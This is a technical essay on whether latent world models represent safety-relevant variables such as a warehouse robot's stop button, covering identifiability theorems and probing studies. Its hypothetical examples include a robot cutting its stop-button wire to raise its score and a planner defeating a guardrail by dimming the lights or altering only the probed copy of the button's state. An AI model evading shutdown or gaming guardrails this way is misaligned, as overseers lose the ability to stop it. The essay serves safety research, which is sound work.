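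The button is down when the code's two digits differ, so neither digit alone gives its state. The wire is intact when the second digit is 0. Suppose the engineer assumes instead that the first digit is the button and the second is the wire. She then assigns utilities of −1 to 00, 1 to 01, −10 to 10 and 0 to 11. During normal work, at 00, her robot takes the shortcut, because cutting the wire raises its score from −1 to 0. If somebody then presses the button, the code becomes 01, where carrying on scores 1 and mending the wire scores −10. There are 24 ways to match the four codes with the four situations, and the model predicts equally well whichever one she assumes.

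Four codes are few enough to decipher by experiment. Code 10 is the only one that no command changes, so it must be the halted robot. Mending the wire turns 01 into 10, so 01 must be the state where the press was ignored. Mending also turns 11 into 00, so the wire must be intact in 00. This is ontology identification done by hand, and it relies on knowing what the commands do. With 192 real numbers, there is no short list of codes to work through, and a real robot's commands are motor torques rather than actions like mending a wire.

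### Two states with one code

If nobody can repair the wire, a model trained only on rewards for parcels may give both dead-button states the code 11. Whatever function $v$ the engineer writes on codes,

$$v(r(0,0))=v(r(1,0))=v(11),$$

so no objective on the latent state can distinguish a pressed button from an unpressed one.

Suppose the robot can also stop itself in software. Stopping is worth 0. Carrying on is worth 1 if the button is up and −10 if somebody has pressed it. The right policy carries on when the button is up and stops when it has been pressed, but a policy that reads codes must treat both states alike. If somebody has pressed the button in a fraction $p$ of cases, carrying on is worth $(1-p)-10p=1-11p$ on average. The robot therefore does best to always stop if $p$ is above 1/11 and to always carry on if $p$ is below 1/11.

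Some merging does no harm. Ravindran and Barto require that merged states give the same expected reward for corresponding actions and have the same chances of moving to each group of states. *DeepMDP* (Gelada, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the video game Asteroids, where the colors of the rocks vary at random and don't affect play, so a model can discard them. The two dead-button states meet Ravindran and Barto's condition when the reward is for parcels alone, but not once the engineer adds a rule about stopping.

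No single objective therefore needs $r$ to be one-to-one. For a rule about the button and the wire, the latent state can omit the color of the parcels, as long as it determines $b$ and $w$ and the dynamics predict them correctly.

### Five requirements

The relabelling argument, applied to an actual robot, depends on five conditions, and each can fail while others hold.

| Requirement | Condition | A failure in the warehouse |
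|---|---|---|
| The information is kept | The latent state determines every variable in the objective | The encoder drops a small button in the corner of the image |
| The dynamics match | $f(r(s),a)=r(F(s,a))$ | The model predicts that the robot keeps moving after a press that would halt it |
| The variable can be located | Someone has a function $g$ with $g(r(s))=b$ | The button is a pattern across 192 entries, and nobody knows which |
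| The match covers planned states | All of the above hold wherever the planner's plans lead | No training image shows a pallet leaning on the button |
| The match lasts | All of the above still hold after further training | An update to the encoder moves the button to a different pattern |

Strictly speaking, a variable is identified only when it has been located. If the latent state keeps the information, a suitable $g$ exists, but finding $g$ requires something that connects the latent state to the human concept, such as labelled examples, an experiment like the one with the four codes, or a mathematical guarantee that training recovers the true variables.

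Ravindran and Barto worked out how much an inexact match can cost. Let $K_r$ be the largest error in the reward, $K_p$ the largest total error in the transition probabilities from any state, and $\delta$ the range of rewards in the model. A policy that is optimal in the approximate model falls short of the true optimum by at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(K_r+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\delta\,\frac{K_p}{2}\right).$$

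The utilities in the four-state example have a range of 11. Suppose the rewards are exact but the model misplaces 1% of the probability in its worst state, so $K_p=0.02$. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, the loss is at most 19.8 out of a possible 110. With $\gamma=0.99$, the formula gives a bound of 2,178, which guarantees nothing because it is about twice the largest possible loss.

$K_r$ and $K_p$ are worst cases over all states, which nobody can measure for a neural network. Gelada and colleagues proved a similar bound using average errors, but the average is over the states that the policy under evaluation visits. A low error on the training data is therefore little assurance for a planner, since the planner chooses which states to visit. $\tilde u$ is also undefined for vectors that no true state produces, and an imperfect prediction can easily produce such a vector.

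Further training can undo a correct match. If an update swaps the codes 00 and 01 but leaves the utilities attached to the same codes, the code for normal work now has utility −10, and the robot can raise its score to −1 by cutting the wire.

### A test of three world models

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, call a latent world model faithful if $r$ is one-to-one and the latent dynamics agree with the world's for every state and action. These are the two assumptions of the relabelling argument. They require the model to represent the full state because they want it to be usable for any task. Their definition makes the latent state a function of the current true state alone. An encoder that must infer a hidden wire from earlier images doesn't fit the definition neatly, since two histories that end in the same state could produce different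 vectors.

To test the dynamics, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider introduced latent rollout consistency, or LRC. They encode the start of a recorded episode, run the latent dynamics forward through the recorded actions for $H$ steps, and compare the result with the encoding of what the camera showed at that point:

$$\mathrm{LRC}(H)=R^2(z_H,\hat z_H).$$

A score of 100% means perfect prediction, 0% means no better than guessing the average, and a negative score means worse than guessing the average. A model could score well by keeping only information that is easy to predict. To check for that, they also trained a probe for each position and velocity, a small network that estimates that variable from the latent state.

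They tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on three simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a pole hinged to a moving cart (CartPole), and touching a target with a two-jointed arm (Reacher). For every combination they trained four copies from different random seeds on images and another four on the true simulator state. These are the CartPole scores at ten steps, including a variant in which the encoder also received the true velocities:

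| Model | True state | Images | Images and true velocities |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2% | 63.8% | 37.9% |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4% | 29.6% | 80.8% |
| LeWorldModel | 100.0% | 96.7% | 99.6% |

The TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 controllers solved tasks even when their rollouts were poor. In one case, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave TD-MPC2 single frames plus velocities. Its consistency fell from 79.5% at ten steps to 5.0% at thirty, yet it earned a reward of 865, almost as much as the version given the true state (878). LeWorldModel predicted its own latent states well over ten steps from images, but it earned only 151, compared with 757 from the true state. It has no learned policy to fall back on, and swinging up the pole takes coordinated actions over more than thirty steps.

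The probes showed that velocity was part of the problem. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider express each probe's error as a percentage of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled labels. In most conditions, the error for positions was between 0% and 7%, with little difference between images and true states. For velocities it was between 3% and 22%, and models with access to the true state did much better. A single image doesn't show motion, so the encoder has to infer velocity from several frames. But velocity can't be the only problem, because when they supplied it directly, DreamerV3 did no better, and TD-MPC2 still performed well below the version that received the true state.

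In another experiment, they scrambled the true CartPole state with a fixed, invertible function before passing it to the encoder, so no information was lost. LeWorldModel solved the task with no scrambling or one layer of it, but failed with two or three layers. Evidently, training can fail to produce a good latent state even when each observation corresponds to exactly one true state.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also ran an experiment very close to the relabelling argument. Their planner worked in scrambled coordinates, using the simulator's exact dynamics translated into those coordinates. With no added noise, a nonlinear probe could recover the state perfectly, but a linear one could not. When they added noise to the dynamics, the reward and LRC both fell while the nonlinear probe stayed perfect, so accurate readout of the present state is weak evidence of accurate predictions. They could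 write the planner's cost function in terms of the cart's position and the pole's angle because they had built the scrambling function and knew its inverse.

For LeWorldModel, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider had no inverse and had to learn one. They trained a decoder on labelled simulator states, passed the predicted latent states through it, and wrote the cost in physical variables. This earned more reward than the system's normal method, which scores plans by distance to the encoded goal. All the LeWorldModel rewards above come from the decoder version. In the warehouse, the equivalent would be a $g$ learned from labelled examples of the button and the wire. Locating the variables doesn't help much if the predictions are wrong, as the poor result from images shows.

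The comparison is uneven in one way. A random exploratory policy generated the test episodes and half of LeWorldModel's training episodes, whereas TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 learned from their own attempts at the task. Unfamiliar situations may explain some of their low scores, but probably not most of the gap, because with true states as input both models scored above 95% on the same kind of test.

In *Recovered or Memorized?*, Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared TD-MPC2's rollouts on the pendulum with those of a program that looks up the most similar stored observation and repeats what followed. At ten steps, the model was significantly better than this program in six of seven training configurations. At 25 steps, no configuration was significantly better than assuming that the pendulum doesn't move. They then altered the latent state and checked whether the predicted consequences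 matched the simulator's. At both ten and 25 steps, the average error in every configuration was larger than if the model had predicted no response. The study is small, and it translates latent states into observations with a linear map plus a constant, which could miss dynamics that the model represents nonlinearly. Still, a planner relies on this kind of prediction when it estimates what would happen if the wire were cut.

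### Where else the knowledge could be

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that a controller can do well with such a poor model because training on a task permits shortcuts, or because the policy and value networks hold predictive information that the dynamics model lacks.

Earlier work on MuZero supports part of this. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) found in *What model does MuZero learn?* that its model predicted rewards less accurately for actions its own policy was less likely to choose. When they made the search weigh all actions equally instead of following the policy network's suggestions, and replaced the value network with random rollouts, planning with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. The policy network had been keeping the search where the model was accurate.

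Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) showed in *Inverting the Bellman Equation* that value functions can contain dynamics. An action's value equals the reward at the next state plus that state's discounted value, so if the values and rewards are known, one can search for the next state that satisfies this equation. They recovered dynamics this way from a Reacher agent that had no world model and had trained on only four goals, all of them positions. The recovered dynamics were accurate enough that policies trained in them were nearly optimal for reaching a target velocity, a kind of goal the agent had never trained on.

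This makes the suggestion plausible for TD-MPC2 but doesn't confirm it, because Letcher and colleagues studied agents that were trained on several goals and had direct access to the state. Their method also requires known states and rewards, so it recovers how the variables change but not where they are in a latent vector. If pressed and unpressed buttons lead to the same future rewards, as with the cut wire, the value function doesn't encode the difference either.

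If the suggestion is right, the robot's competence comes mostly from networks that a guardrail on predicted states doesn't use, because the guardrail relies on the dynamics model. The robot could stack parcels well for years, and that record would be no evidence that the dynamics model correctly predicts what happens to the wire.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present their results as counterexamples to the belief that success at a task implies an accurate model, and three toy tasks are enough for that. They also argue that a model that can't learn accurate dynamics in these tasks is unlikely to do so in harder settings. This is less certain, because LeWorldModel trained on 2,000 episodes per task, and a model trained on a million hours of video, like V-JEPA 2, might estimate velocities much better.

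The tasks also have no random events and nothing resembling a stop button. A pole's angle changes constantly and affects everything that follows, whereas a button may stay up for months. A model could easily get a high LRC without predicting the button, because the score weights each entry of the latent state by how much it varies. If the button occupied one of 192 equally variable entries, and the model predicted the other 191 perfectly but did no better on that one than guessing its average value, the model's LRC would be 99.5%.

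## Can training alone recover the world's variables?

An engineer would have much less to search for if she knew in advance what form the stop button takes in a trained latent state. Researchers in identifiability theory look for theorems that would establish this. Training identifies the variables behind the data if every model that reaches the lowest possible loss contains those variables, up to a stated ambiguity such as their order or signs. Each theorem depends on assumptions about how the world produces images and about the training loss, and it guarantees nothing if either set fails.

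### Why independence is not enough

The theory builds on independent component analysis, or ICA, which separates mixed signals into the sources that produced them. If several people talk in a room with several microphones, each microphone records a weighted sum of the voices. ICA can recover the voices from the recordings alone if the voices are statistically independent and don't follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.

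Moving a parcel changes a camera image in a highly nonlinear way, and nonlinear mixtures have no unique set of independent sources unless something more is known about them. Hyvärinen and Pajunen established this in 1999, and Locatello and colleagues revisited it for learned representations in 2019. *SplitJEPA* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the ambiguity with two variables $u$ and $v$. Replacing $u$ with $u+v^2$ turns the states (2, 1) and (2, 2), which share $u=2$, into (3, 1) and (6, 2). A renderer that first subtracts $v^2$ from the new variable draws the same images. Both descriptions therefore fit every image, but the first variable is the same in both states under the original description and different under the new one.

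Requiring independent variables rules out this replacement, because $u+v^2$ depends on $v$. But the requirement still allows a twist that Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero use as a test case in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026). The twist rotates each point $(u,v)$ around the origin by an angle of $\pi$ times its distance from the origin, so (1, 0) moves to (−1, 0) but (0.5, 0) moves to (0, 0.5). If $u$ and $v$ are independent zero-mean Gaussians with equal variance, their joint distribution is uniform around every circle centered on the origin, so the twist leaves it unchanged. The new coordinates are therefore also independent Gaussians, even though each is a nonlinear mixture of $u$ and $v$.

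Researchers get around the problem by adding information that single images lack. One source is a sequence of images over time. If $u$ and $v$ change slowly, successive points lie close together, but the twist turns them by different angles and tends to move them apart. Favoring slowly changing features therefore counts against the twist. Interventions also help, because an action that moves only the gripper shows which features track the gripper. Labels give some of the values directly.

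### How LeJEPA uses time

LeJEPA, a training method from Balestriero and LeCun, needs no labels or interventions. It trains an encoder to give similar encodings to related views, such as two nearby video frames, while a regularizer called SIGReg keeps the encodings close to a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction. LeWorldModel adds actions and a predictor to this method.

Klindt and colleagues consider a world with $N$ variables $s=(s_1,\dots,s_N)$. Each variable evolves independently of the others and has the same distribution at both moments, and its next value is a function of its current value plus independent noise. For their main theorem, the variables are standard Gaussians (mean 0, variance 1) that follow

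$$s'=\rho s+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between successive views. With $r$ again the map from true states to latent states, and with as many latent entries as variables, training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|r(s')-r(s)\|^2 = 2N-2\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbb{E}[r_i(s')\,r_i(s)]$$

under the constraint that $r(s)$ is also standard Gaussian. The best encoder is therefore the one whose entries correlate most strongly from one view to the next.

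Take a single variable. The feature $s$ itself has correlation $\rho$. The quadratic feature $(s^2-1)/\sqrt2$ also has mean 0 and variance 1, but

$$\mathbb{E}[s'^2-1\mid s]=\rho^2 s^2+(1-\rho^2)-1=\rho^2(s^2-1),$$

so its correlation is only $\rho^2$. The same happens at every degree. Any feature with finite variance is a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another when $s$ is Gaussian, and the one of degree $k$ has correlation $\rho^k$. If $w_k$ is the share of a feature's variance at degree $k$, its total correlation is

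$$w_1\rho+w_2\rho^2+w_3\rho^3+\cdots\le\rho,$$

with equality only if $w_1=1$. For $\rho=0.9$, a linear feature scores 0.9, a quadratic one 0.81 and an even mixture of the two 0.855. Every bit of nonlinearity raises the loss.

The optimal encoder is therefore linear, and the Gaussian constraint leaves only

$$r(s)=Qs,$$

where $Q$ is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The latent states also follow the same law of motion as the true ones. Klindt and colleagues checked their proofs with the proof assistant Lean, taking some standard lemmas as given. In simulations that met the assumptions, a linear map from latent states to true variables achieved an $R^2$ above 0.999 with up to 2,048 variables, and with 4,096 once they used larger training batches.

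This is a striking result for a method that uses no labels. It reduces the unknown from a nonlinear function to a rotation, which leaves much less to determine.

### One coordinate, two facts

Suppose the warehouse has just two variables, both standardized: $s_1$ is the distance from the robot to the nearest person, and $s_2$ is the brightness of the lights. Training recovers them up to a rotation of 30 degrees:

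$$z_1=0.866\,s_1-0.5\,s_2,\qquad z_2=0.5\,s_1+0.866\,s_2.$$

An engineer who takes $z_1$ for the distance might write a guardrail that stops the robot whenever $z_1$ falls below −1.

| Situation | Distance $s_1$ | Brightness $s_2$ | $z_1$ | Guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person close, lights dim | −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.55 | Robot carries on |
| Person at a moderate distance, lights bright | −0.5 | 1.5 | −1.18 | Robot stops |

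The guardrail doesn't stop the robot in the dangerous case but does stop it in the safer one. A planner could also satisfy the guardrail by dimming the lights, since lowering $s_2$ raises $z_1$.

Labels fix this cheaply. Suppose someone measures the distance in two situations. In one, $s=(1,0)$, the latent state is (0.866, 0.5) and the label is 1. In the other, $s=(0,1)$, the latent state is (−0.5, 0.866) and the label is 0. Only one pair of weights fits both labels:

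$$s_1=0.866\,z_1+0.5\,z_2.$$

With 192 variables and no noise, 192 labelled examples would be enough, provided that their latent states are linearly independent. If people approached the robot only in dim light, for instance, the examples couldn't separate distance from brightness. The most valuable part of the result for a safety rule may be that, if the theorem holds exactly, a readout fitted on ordinary situations is also correct in unusual ones, because the same matrix $Q$ applies throughout.

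Klindt and colleagues also prove that planning in the latent state yields the same actions at the same total cost as planning with the true variables, if the costs don't change when the state is rotated and the transitions for each action carry over to the latent state. The result suits goals given as pictures, because a planner can measure how far the robot is from its goal without knowing the rotation $Q$. Rotations preserve distances, so $\|Qs-Qs_g\|=\|s-s_g\|$.

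A cost on one named variable, such as "keep $s_1$ above −1", has no such protection, because it depends on a particular direction and a rotation changes that direction. Most of LeCun's guardrail objectives are of this kind, so the theorem doesn't cover them until labels identify the direction. The theorem also takes the action-conditioned dynamics as given, although the version of LeJEPA covered by the identifiability proof has no actions. When Klindt and colleagues added a learned predictor, recovery hardly changed in their experiments, but they warn that a flexible predictor could absorb a nonlinear distortion of the encoder.

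### The stop button against the assumptions

A stop button is either up or down, so its state isn't Gaussian. Klindt and colleagues defend Gaussian variables by saying that quantities relevant to a task often sum many small influences, which tends to produce a bell curve. They call this an argument rather than evidence, and it doesn't apply to a button.

Their second theorem shows that, among worlds with independent, stationary variables and additive noise, only Gaussian ones guarantee linear recovery. For a continuous variable with density $p$, the most predictable feature is always a monotonic function of the variable, which preserves the order of its values but may stretch the gaps between them. That function is linear only if the slope of $\log p$ is linear, and integrating a linear slope gives the log density of a Gaussian. The proof treats the variable as a continuous process that can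 take any real value, so the theorem doesn't cover a two-valued button either.

*Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) finds that the Gaussian loses its unique status for variables such as directions and joint angles, which lie on circles and spheres rather than straight lines. It recommends matching the shape of the latent distribution to the geometry of the variables. This extends the theory to more kinds of variables, but the designer must know something about them beforehand.

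A trained encoder can still preserve whether the button is pressed. If the button is pressed 1% of the time, the encoder could place those states above 2.33 on one coordinate and all others below, and use another variable to spread the values within each range so that the coordinate is exactly Gaussian. A threshold at 2.33 would then recover the button's state. But the theorem does not imply that training will find this arrangement.

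The warehouse violates other assumptions too. The theorem requires every variable to evolve independently, but a stop button is meant to influence other variables. Once someone presses it, the parcel count stops rising. The parcel count also isn't stationary, because it only goes up. An encoder that receives one image can satisfy $r(s)=Qs$ only if the image determines every variable, and an image doesn't show a wire behind a panel.

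A real warehouse also has far more than 192 variables. In experiments with eight true variables and a smaller latent state, Klindt and colleagues found that the encoder kept as many dimensions of the true state as the latent state could hold and lost the rest. Which dimensions it keeps is an open question.

Klindt and colleagues' test on the Reacher arm shows what can happen when the theorem's assumptions don't hold. When they drew the joint angles from a Gaussian process, with a correlation of 0.99 between views, recovery from images reached an $R^2$ of 0.95. When they instead used 10,000 episodes recorded from a trained controller, a linear map from the true angles to the latent state never exceeded an $R^2$ of 0.50. With pairs of consecutive frames, a linear readout of the second joint did no better than guessing its average. Several assumptions fail at once in these recordings, so the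 experiment can't show which failure made recovery worse. They recommend training data that resembles a random walk through the possible states, but logs from a working warehouse robot look much more like the controller's episodes.

### Small average errors

No trained network reaches the exact optimum, so a third theorem bounds the error of an imperfect one. Let $\delta$ be the amount by which the loss exceeds the best value for a linear encoder, and $\varepsilon$ the distance between the covariance matrix of the latent states and the identity matrix. Then some rotation $Q$ satisfies

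$$\mathbb{E}\,\|r(s)-Qs\|^2\le D+(\varepsilon+D)^2,\qquad D=\frac{\delta}{2\rho(1-\rho)}.$$

With $\rho=0.9$, $\varepsilon=0$ and $\delta=0.0018$, $D$ is 0.01 and the bound is 0.0101. The theorem still requires a Gaussian world, but there a nearly optimal encoder is, on average, nearly a rotation.

For safety, the average is the weak point. Suppose the encoder is perfect in 9,999 steps out of 10,000 and has a squared error of 100 in the remaining one. The mean squared error is

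$$\frac{100}{10{,}000}=0.01.$$

Each variable has a standard deviation of 1, so a squared error of 100 puts the latent state ten standard deviations from where it should be. The rare state might be the one in which a pallet leans against the stop button. The average gives that state almost no weight, but the planner may still select actions that lead to it. Klindt and colleagues report that the training loss reliably indicates how well the variables have been recovered, but it is also an average, so it can be low even when the error in a rare state is large.

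### Separating the variables without labels

To remove the rotation as well, training needs more information than the distribution of latent states, because rotating a round Gaussian leaves it unchanged. In *DSReg*, Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) look instead at how the images depend on the latent state. They describe a household robot that should slide a cup to the left without disturbing a knife. If one learned coordinate mixes the positions of both, a correction meant for the cup also shifts the knife.

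DSReg relies on each variable's footprint, the set of pixels (or other observed quantities) that it affects. If a person's distance affects 100 pixels and the lighting affects all 10,000 pixels in the image, there are 10,100 dependencies between the two true variables and the pixels. After a 30-degree rotation, both coordinates contain some lighting, so each affects all 10,000 pixels and the total is 20,000. DSReg searches for the rotation with the fewest dependencies.

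Zheng and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers every variable up to order and sign, under three conditions. Training must already have recovered the variables up to a rotation. No two variables may have the same footprint, although one footprint may contain another. The effects of different variables on a pixel must not systematically cancel out. In practice, they estimate the dependencies with local regressions and minimize the sum of their absolute sizes, which is easier to optimize than their number. The procedure works on an already trained model and loses no information, because it only rotates the latent state.

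In simulations, DSReg separated the variables almost perfectly, even when their footprints differed in only one observed feature. When two variables had identical footprints, it failed to separate them, as the theory allows, but still found the plane they span. On encoders trained from pixels, it matched a rotation fitted to the true labels. All the tests used simulated or rendered scenes, and Zheng and colleagues haven't yet tried the method on a physical robot.

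The distinct footprints condition may be harder to satisfy for camera images than it first appears, because a parcel's horizontal and vertical positions could easily affect exactly the same pixels. A hidden wire affects no pixels, but the initial training step has already excluded it.

### Learning from varied actions

*I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) presents an action-modulated JEPA, or A-JEPA, which replaces the Gaussian assumption with interventions. Each variable may depend on earlier values of other variables and on the robot's action, so a button can halt the motors. Training rewards the model for predicting the next latent state and for keeping the latent states spread out. The theorem still requires the images to determine the full state. It also requires $2N+1$ actions whose effects on the $N$ state variables differ enough, or 385 actions for 192 variables.

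If these conditions hold, each latent entry is an invertible function of a single true variable. The order of the entries remains unknown, and their scale may be distorted. For example, distance might appear as its logarithm.

Liu and colleagues measured recovery by matching each latent entry with a true variable and averaging the correlations. In simulations, the score rose from 0.857 with five different actions to 0.959 with fifty. It fell to 0.531 when they removed enough of the observations to hide part of the state. On OGB, a visual control task, a nonlinear decoder recovered the state from a rival model, PLDM, with an $R^2$ of 0.989, but PLDM's matching score was only 0.485. PLDM's latent entries therefore contained nearly all the information about the state but mixed the true variables together. They also trained A-JEPA on recordings of three kinds of robot and had it predict the latent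 states of two kinds it had never seen. Its predictions kept an $R^2$ above 0.90 for twenty steps.

The condition on actions is awkward for corrigibility because it fails for any variable that no action affects. The theorem compares how the probability of each variable's next value changes from one action to another, and for such a variable that comparison is zero throughout. A button that only people press is one of these variables whenever the robot's behaviour doesn't influence whether they press it, and a robot with no influence over its stop button is close to what designers want. Designers could have people press the button on a schedule during training and record each press as an action, but those records would already be labels for the button. The theorem also differentiates probability densities, which a two-valued variable like the button doesn't have.

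### Matched pairs

SplitJEPA aims for less than full separation. Hua and colleagues divide the state into facts $s_H$ that stay the same within a matched pair of observations and facts $s_L$ that may differ. Two views of a robot in the same position, under different lighting, would be such a pair. They assume a Gaussian world, so that training recovers the state up to a rotation, and reserve part of the latent state for the shared facts:

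$$r_H=A_{11}s_H+A_{12}s_L.$$

Within a matched pair, $s_H$ cancels and the two values of $r_H$ differ by $A_{12}\,\Delta s_L$. Training pushes this difference to zero. If the differences $\Delta s_L$ cover every direction across the set of pairs, $A_{12}$ must be zero, and because the full map is a rotation, the other part can't depend on the shared facts either. Variables may still be mixed within each part. The differences must cover every direction because if camera angle and lighting always change in a fixed proportion, some combination of them never changes, and the method will treat it as a shared fact.

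Hua and colleagues tested the separation on simulated data, using the same frozen encoder for every method. A linear map recovered the full state with an $R^2$ of about 0.998 in every case. For the shared part alone, $R^2$ was also 0.998 with matched pairs, but 0.961 without pairs and 0.713 with shuffled pairs. They then trained simulated robot arms to push a cube and moved the camera. The policy that used only the shared part succeeded in 71.5% of trials, compared with 25.0% for LeJEPA features and 12.8% for raw images. On the harder task of picking up the cube, with the same camera change, the success rate was 30.3% for the shared part and about 10% for each alternative.

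An engineer could use this method to recover a single variable by collecting pairs of images that share the position of the button and differ in every other respect. If the assumptions held, the shared part would be one number, equal to the button's position up to sign. But someone has to know that the button is in the same position in both images to collect the pairs, and that knowledge is effectively a label.

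### Recovered but unnamed

Even if every assumption held and training recovered the robot's three variables $b$, $w$ and $n$ exactly, up to order and sign, an engineer would face the problem of the shuffled codes again. There are six possible orders and eight combinations of signs, so there would be 48 ways to match the three numbers to the button, the wire and the parcel count. No identifiability theorem implies that people have concepts for the recovered variables, either.

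In the ideal case, identifiability can reduce the labelling needed to name a variable to one well-chosen pair of photographs, but somebody still has to know what the photographs show. If someone photographs the scene, presses the button and photographs it again before anything else changes, one latent entry differs between the two images, and that entry represents the button. One pair can also be enough when the latent state is rotated. In the two-variable example, two states that differ only by one unit of distance have latent states that differ by (0.866, 0.5), and these two numbers are also the weights for calculating the distance from the latent state.

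## What can be read out of the latent world models that exist today?

An engineer who has labels doesn't need a theorem to look for the stop button in a model's latent states. She records those states in situations where she knows the button's position, then trains a probe to predict the position from them. If the probe also works on new recordings, the position is decodable. Researchers have decoded many physical quantities this way.

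A decodable variable may have no effect on what the robot does. Suppose a probe reads the state of the wire perfectly. The dynamics model may still predict that pressing the button will halt the robot whether or not the wire is intact, in which case its predictions don't use the variable. Even if the predictions are right, the state of the wire affects the planner's choice only if its objective scores halting and continuing differently.

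Each of these claims needs its own experiment. A probe is enough to show that a variable is decodable. Showing that the predictions use it requires checking that they change with the variable in the same way the world does. Showing that the planner acts on it requires changing the variable and observing that the planner chooses a different action.

### Physics in video encoders

*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on every layer of V-JEPA 2 and of VideoMAE-v2, an encoder that learns by reconstructing hidden patches of video. Some probes were trained to distinguish ordinary videos from impossible ones, in which an object vanishes, changes shape or suddenly reverses its path. In V-JEPA 2, their accuracy jumped from about 50% (chance) to between 85% and 95% roughly a third of the way through the network. Other probes could decode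 a simulated ball's speed from the earliest layers, but its direction became decodable only at the one-third point.

The physical information was easiest to read in the middle layers and became harder to read toward the output. This is inconvenient because the robot version of V-JEPA 2 plans with the encoder's output.

No single axis of the latent space held the ball's direction. Joseph and colleagues trained a linear probe, removed the axis it had used, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until no probe did better than chance. This took 40 to 50 rounds a third of the way through the network and up to 80 near the output. They then edited the latent states to give the ball a chosen direction. When they changed one axis, the decoded direction was still more than 80 degrees off target. When they changed all the axes at layer 8, the error fell below half a degree.

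If a model represents a stop button this way, a guardrail based on one linear probe reads only one of several dozen partly redundant copies of the button's state. The copies may agree on ordinary recordings, but a planner scores predicted states, where errors in the model's dynamics could make the copies diverge. A plan could then satisfy the guardrail by changing the copy that the probe reads while the others still represent a pressed button.

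Joseph and colleagues also suppressed attention between nearby patches of video in the layers about a third of the way through the encoders. The $R^2$ for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14, and accuracy on impossible videos fell from 78.3% to 61.7%. Accuracy at classifying still images hardly changed. Decoding motion therefore depends heavily on these layers. But Joseph and colleagues studied only the encoders and measured the effects with probes, so the experiments don't show that a predictor or planner uses the information.

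In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) sorted V-JEPA 2's latent vectors into eight discrete symbols without using labels, then tested whether the symbols differed between kinds of action. Liu compared pairs of action categories as proxies for differences in grasp angle, object shape and movement timing. All three comparisons were statistically significant, but the symbols carried only 0.036 to 0.117 bits of information about the category. That is about as much information as a yes-or-no test provides if it is right 61% to 70% of the time and the two categories are equally common. Videos of different actions also differ in many ways besides grasp angle or shape, so the result can't establish that a symbol represents either.

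*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) tried to change what a smaller VideoMAE model represents as physically possible. A concept activation vector is the axis along which a linear probe separates examples with a concept from examples without it. Alam's probe for impossible videos was 70.1% accurate at layer 5. Pushing the hidden states a short way along its axis raised the average probability of "impossible" from 0.595 to 1, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 0.

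This is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the axis and the score both came from the same probe. A linear probe's output depends on the position along that axis, so a large enough push must change the output, even if the probe was trained on random labels. Alam also reports that edits at layers 6 to 11 had no effect, but the probe measured the result at layer 5, which later layers can't influence. The lack of effect therefore doesn't support Alam's conclusion that the physics representation is localized at layer 5 and before. A better test would check whether the edit changes the video patches that the model reconstructs.

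### What the predictions depend on

In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested the predictions of V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. The model predicted the latent features of the next part of a video, and they measured surprise as the difference between the predicted and actual features. Surprise consistently separated videos that violated physics from videos that didn't. Even a model with 115 million parameters and another trained on a single week of video both performed well above chance. The predictions evidently depend on some regularities of physical objects, but a surprise score doesn't locate the variables behind the predictions.

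*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* combines probes with interventions on IRIS and DIAMOND, two world models trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Linear probes could read the objects' positions and the score. Shifting hidden states along the probes' axes changed the models' predictions in a correlated way. Unlike the encoder studies, this provides evidence that the models use these variables to make predictions, but it comes from games with only a few moving objects.

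*What Can Latent World Models Know?* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation built to distinguish the information a probe can read out of a model from the information the model uses. A robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness, none of which is visible in a single image. Drag determines how quickly a sliding object slows down, and stiffness determines how sharply the force rises on contact. The world models have about five million parameters and differ in which sensor readings they receive and which they must predict.

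A linear probe couldn't read stiffness from a model that received touch readings without having to predict them ($R^2$ of −0.01). The $R^2$ was 0.43 for a model that predicted touch without receiving it and 0.50 for a model that did both. A network trained directly on the raw sensor readings reached 0.78, so even the best world model made only part of the available information easy to read.

Tan and colleagues attribute this to the training loss. With a squared error, representing a variable reduces the loss only if the variable changes the expected value of something the model has to predict. Stiffness barely affects how an object moves, so a model that predicts only visual features gains almost nothing by representing it. When they removed moments of contact from the touch loss, stiffness could no longer be read out.

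The same pattern appeared in recordings from a real robot. A probe recovered the force input from a network with random weights with an $R^2$ of 0.91, because the network passed that input through so directly. After training on visual targets alone, $R^2$ was −0.16, but it was 0.88 when the targets included force. For the warehouse robot, feeding the stop signal $d$ into the encoder may therefore not be enough to keep $d$ readable. The model should also be trained to predict $d$, on data that includes presses.

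To measure use, Tan and colleagues compared how strongly a variable affects the model's forecast with how strongly it affects the simulator's outcome:

$$S=\frac{\text{change in the forecast per unit of the variable}}{\text{change in the true outcome per unit of the variable}}.$$

If adding one unit of drag shortens a slide by 10 centimetres in the simulator and by 5 in the forecast, $S$ is 0.5. $S$ is 1 when the forecast changes with the variable as much as the simulator's outcome does, and 0 when the forecast does not change with the variable.

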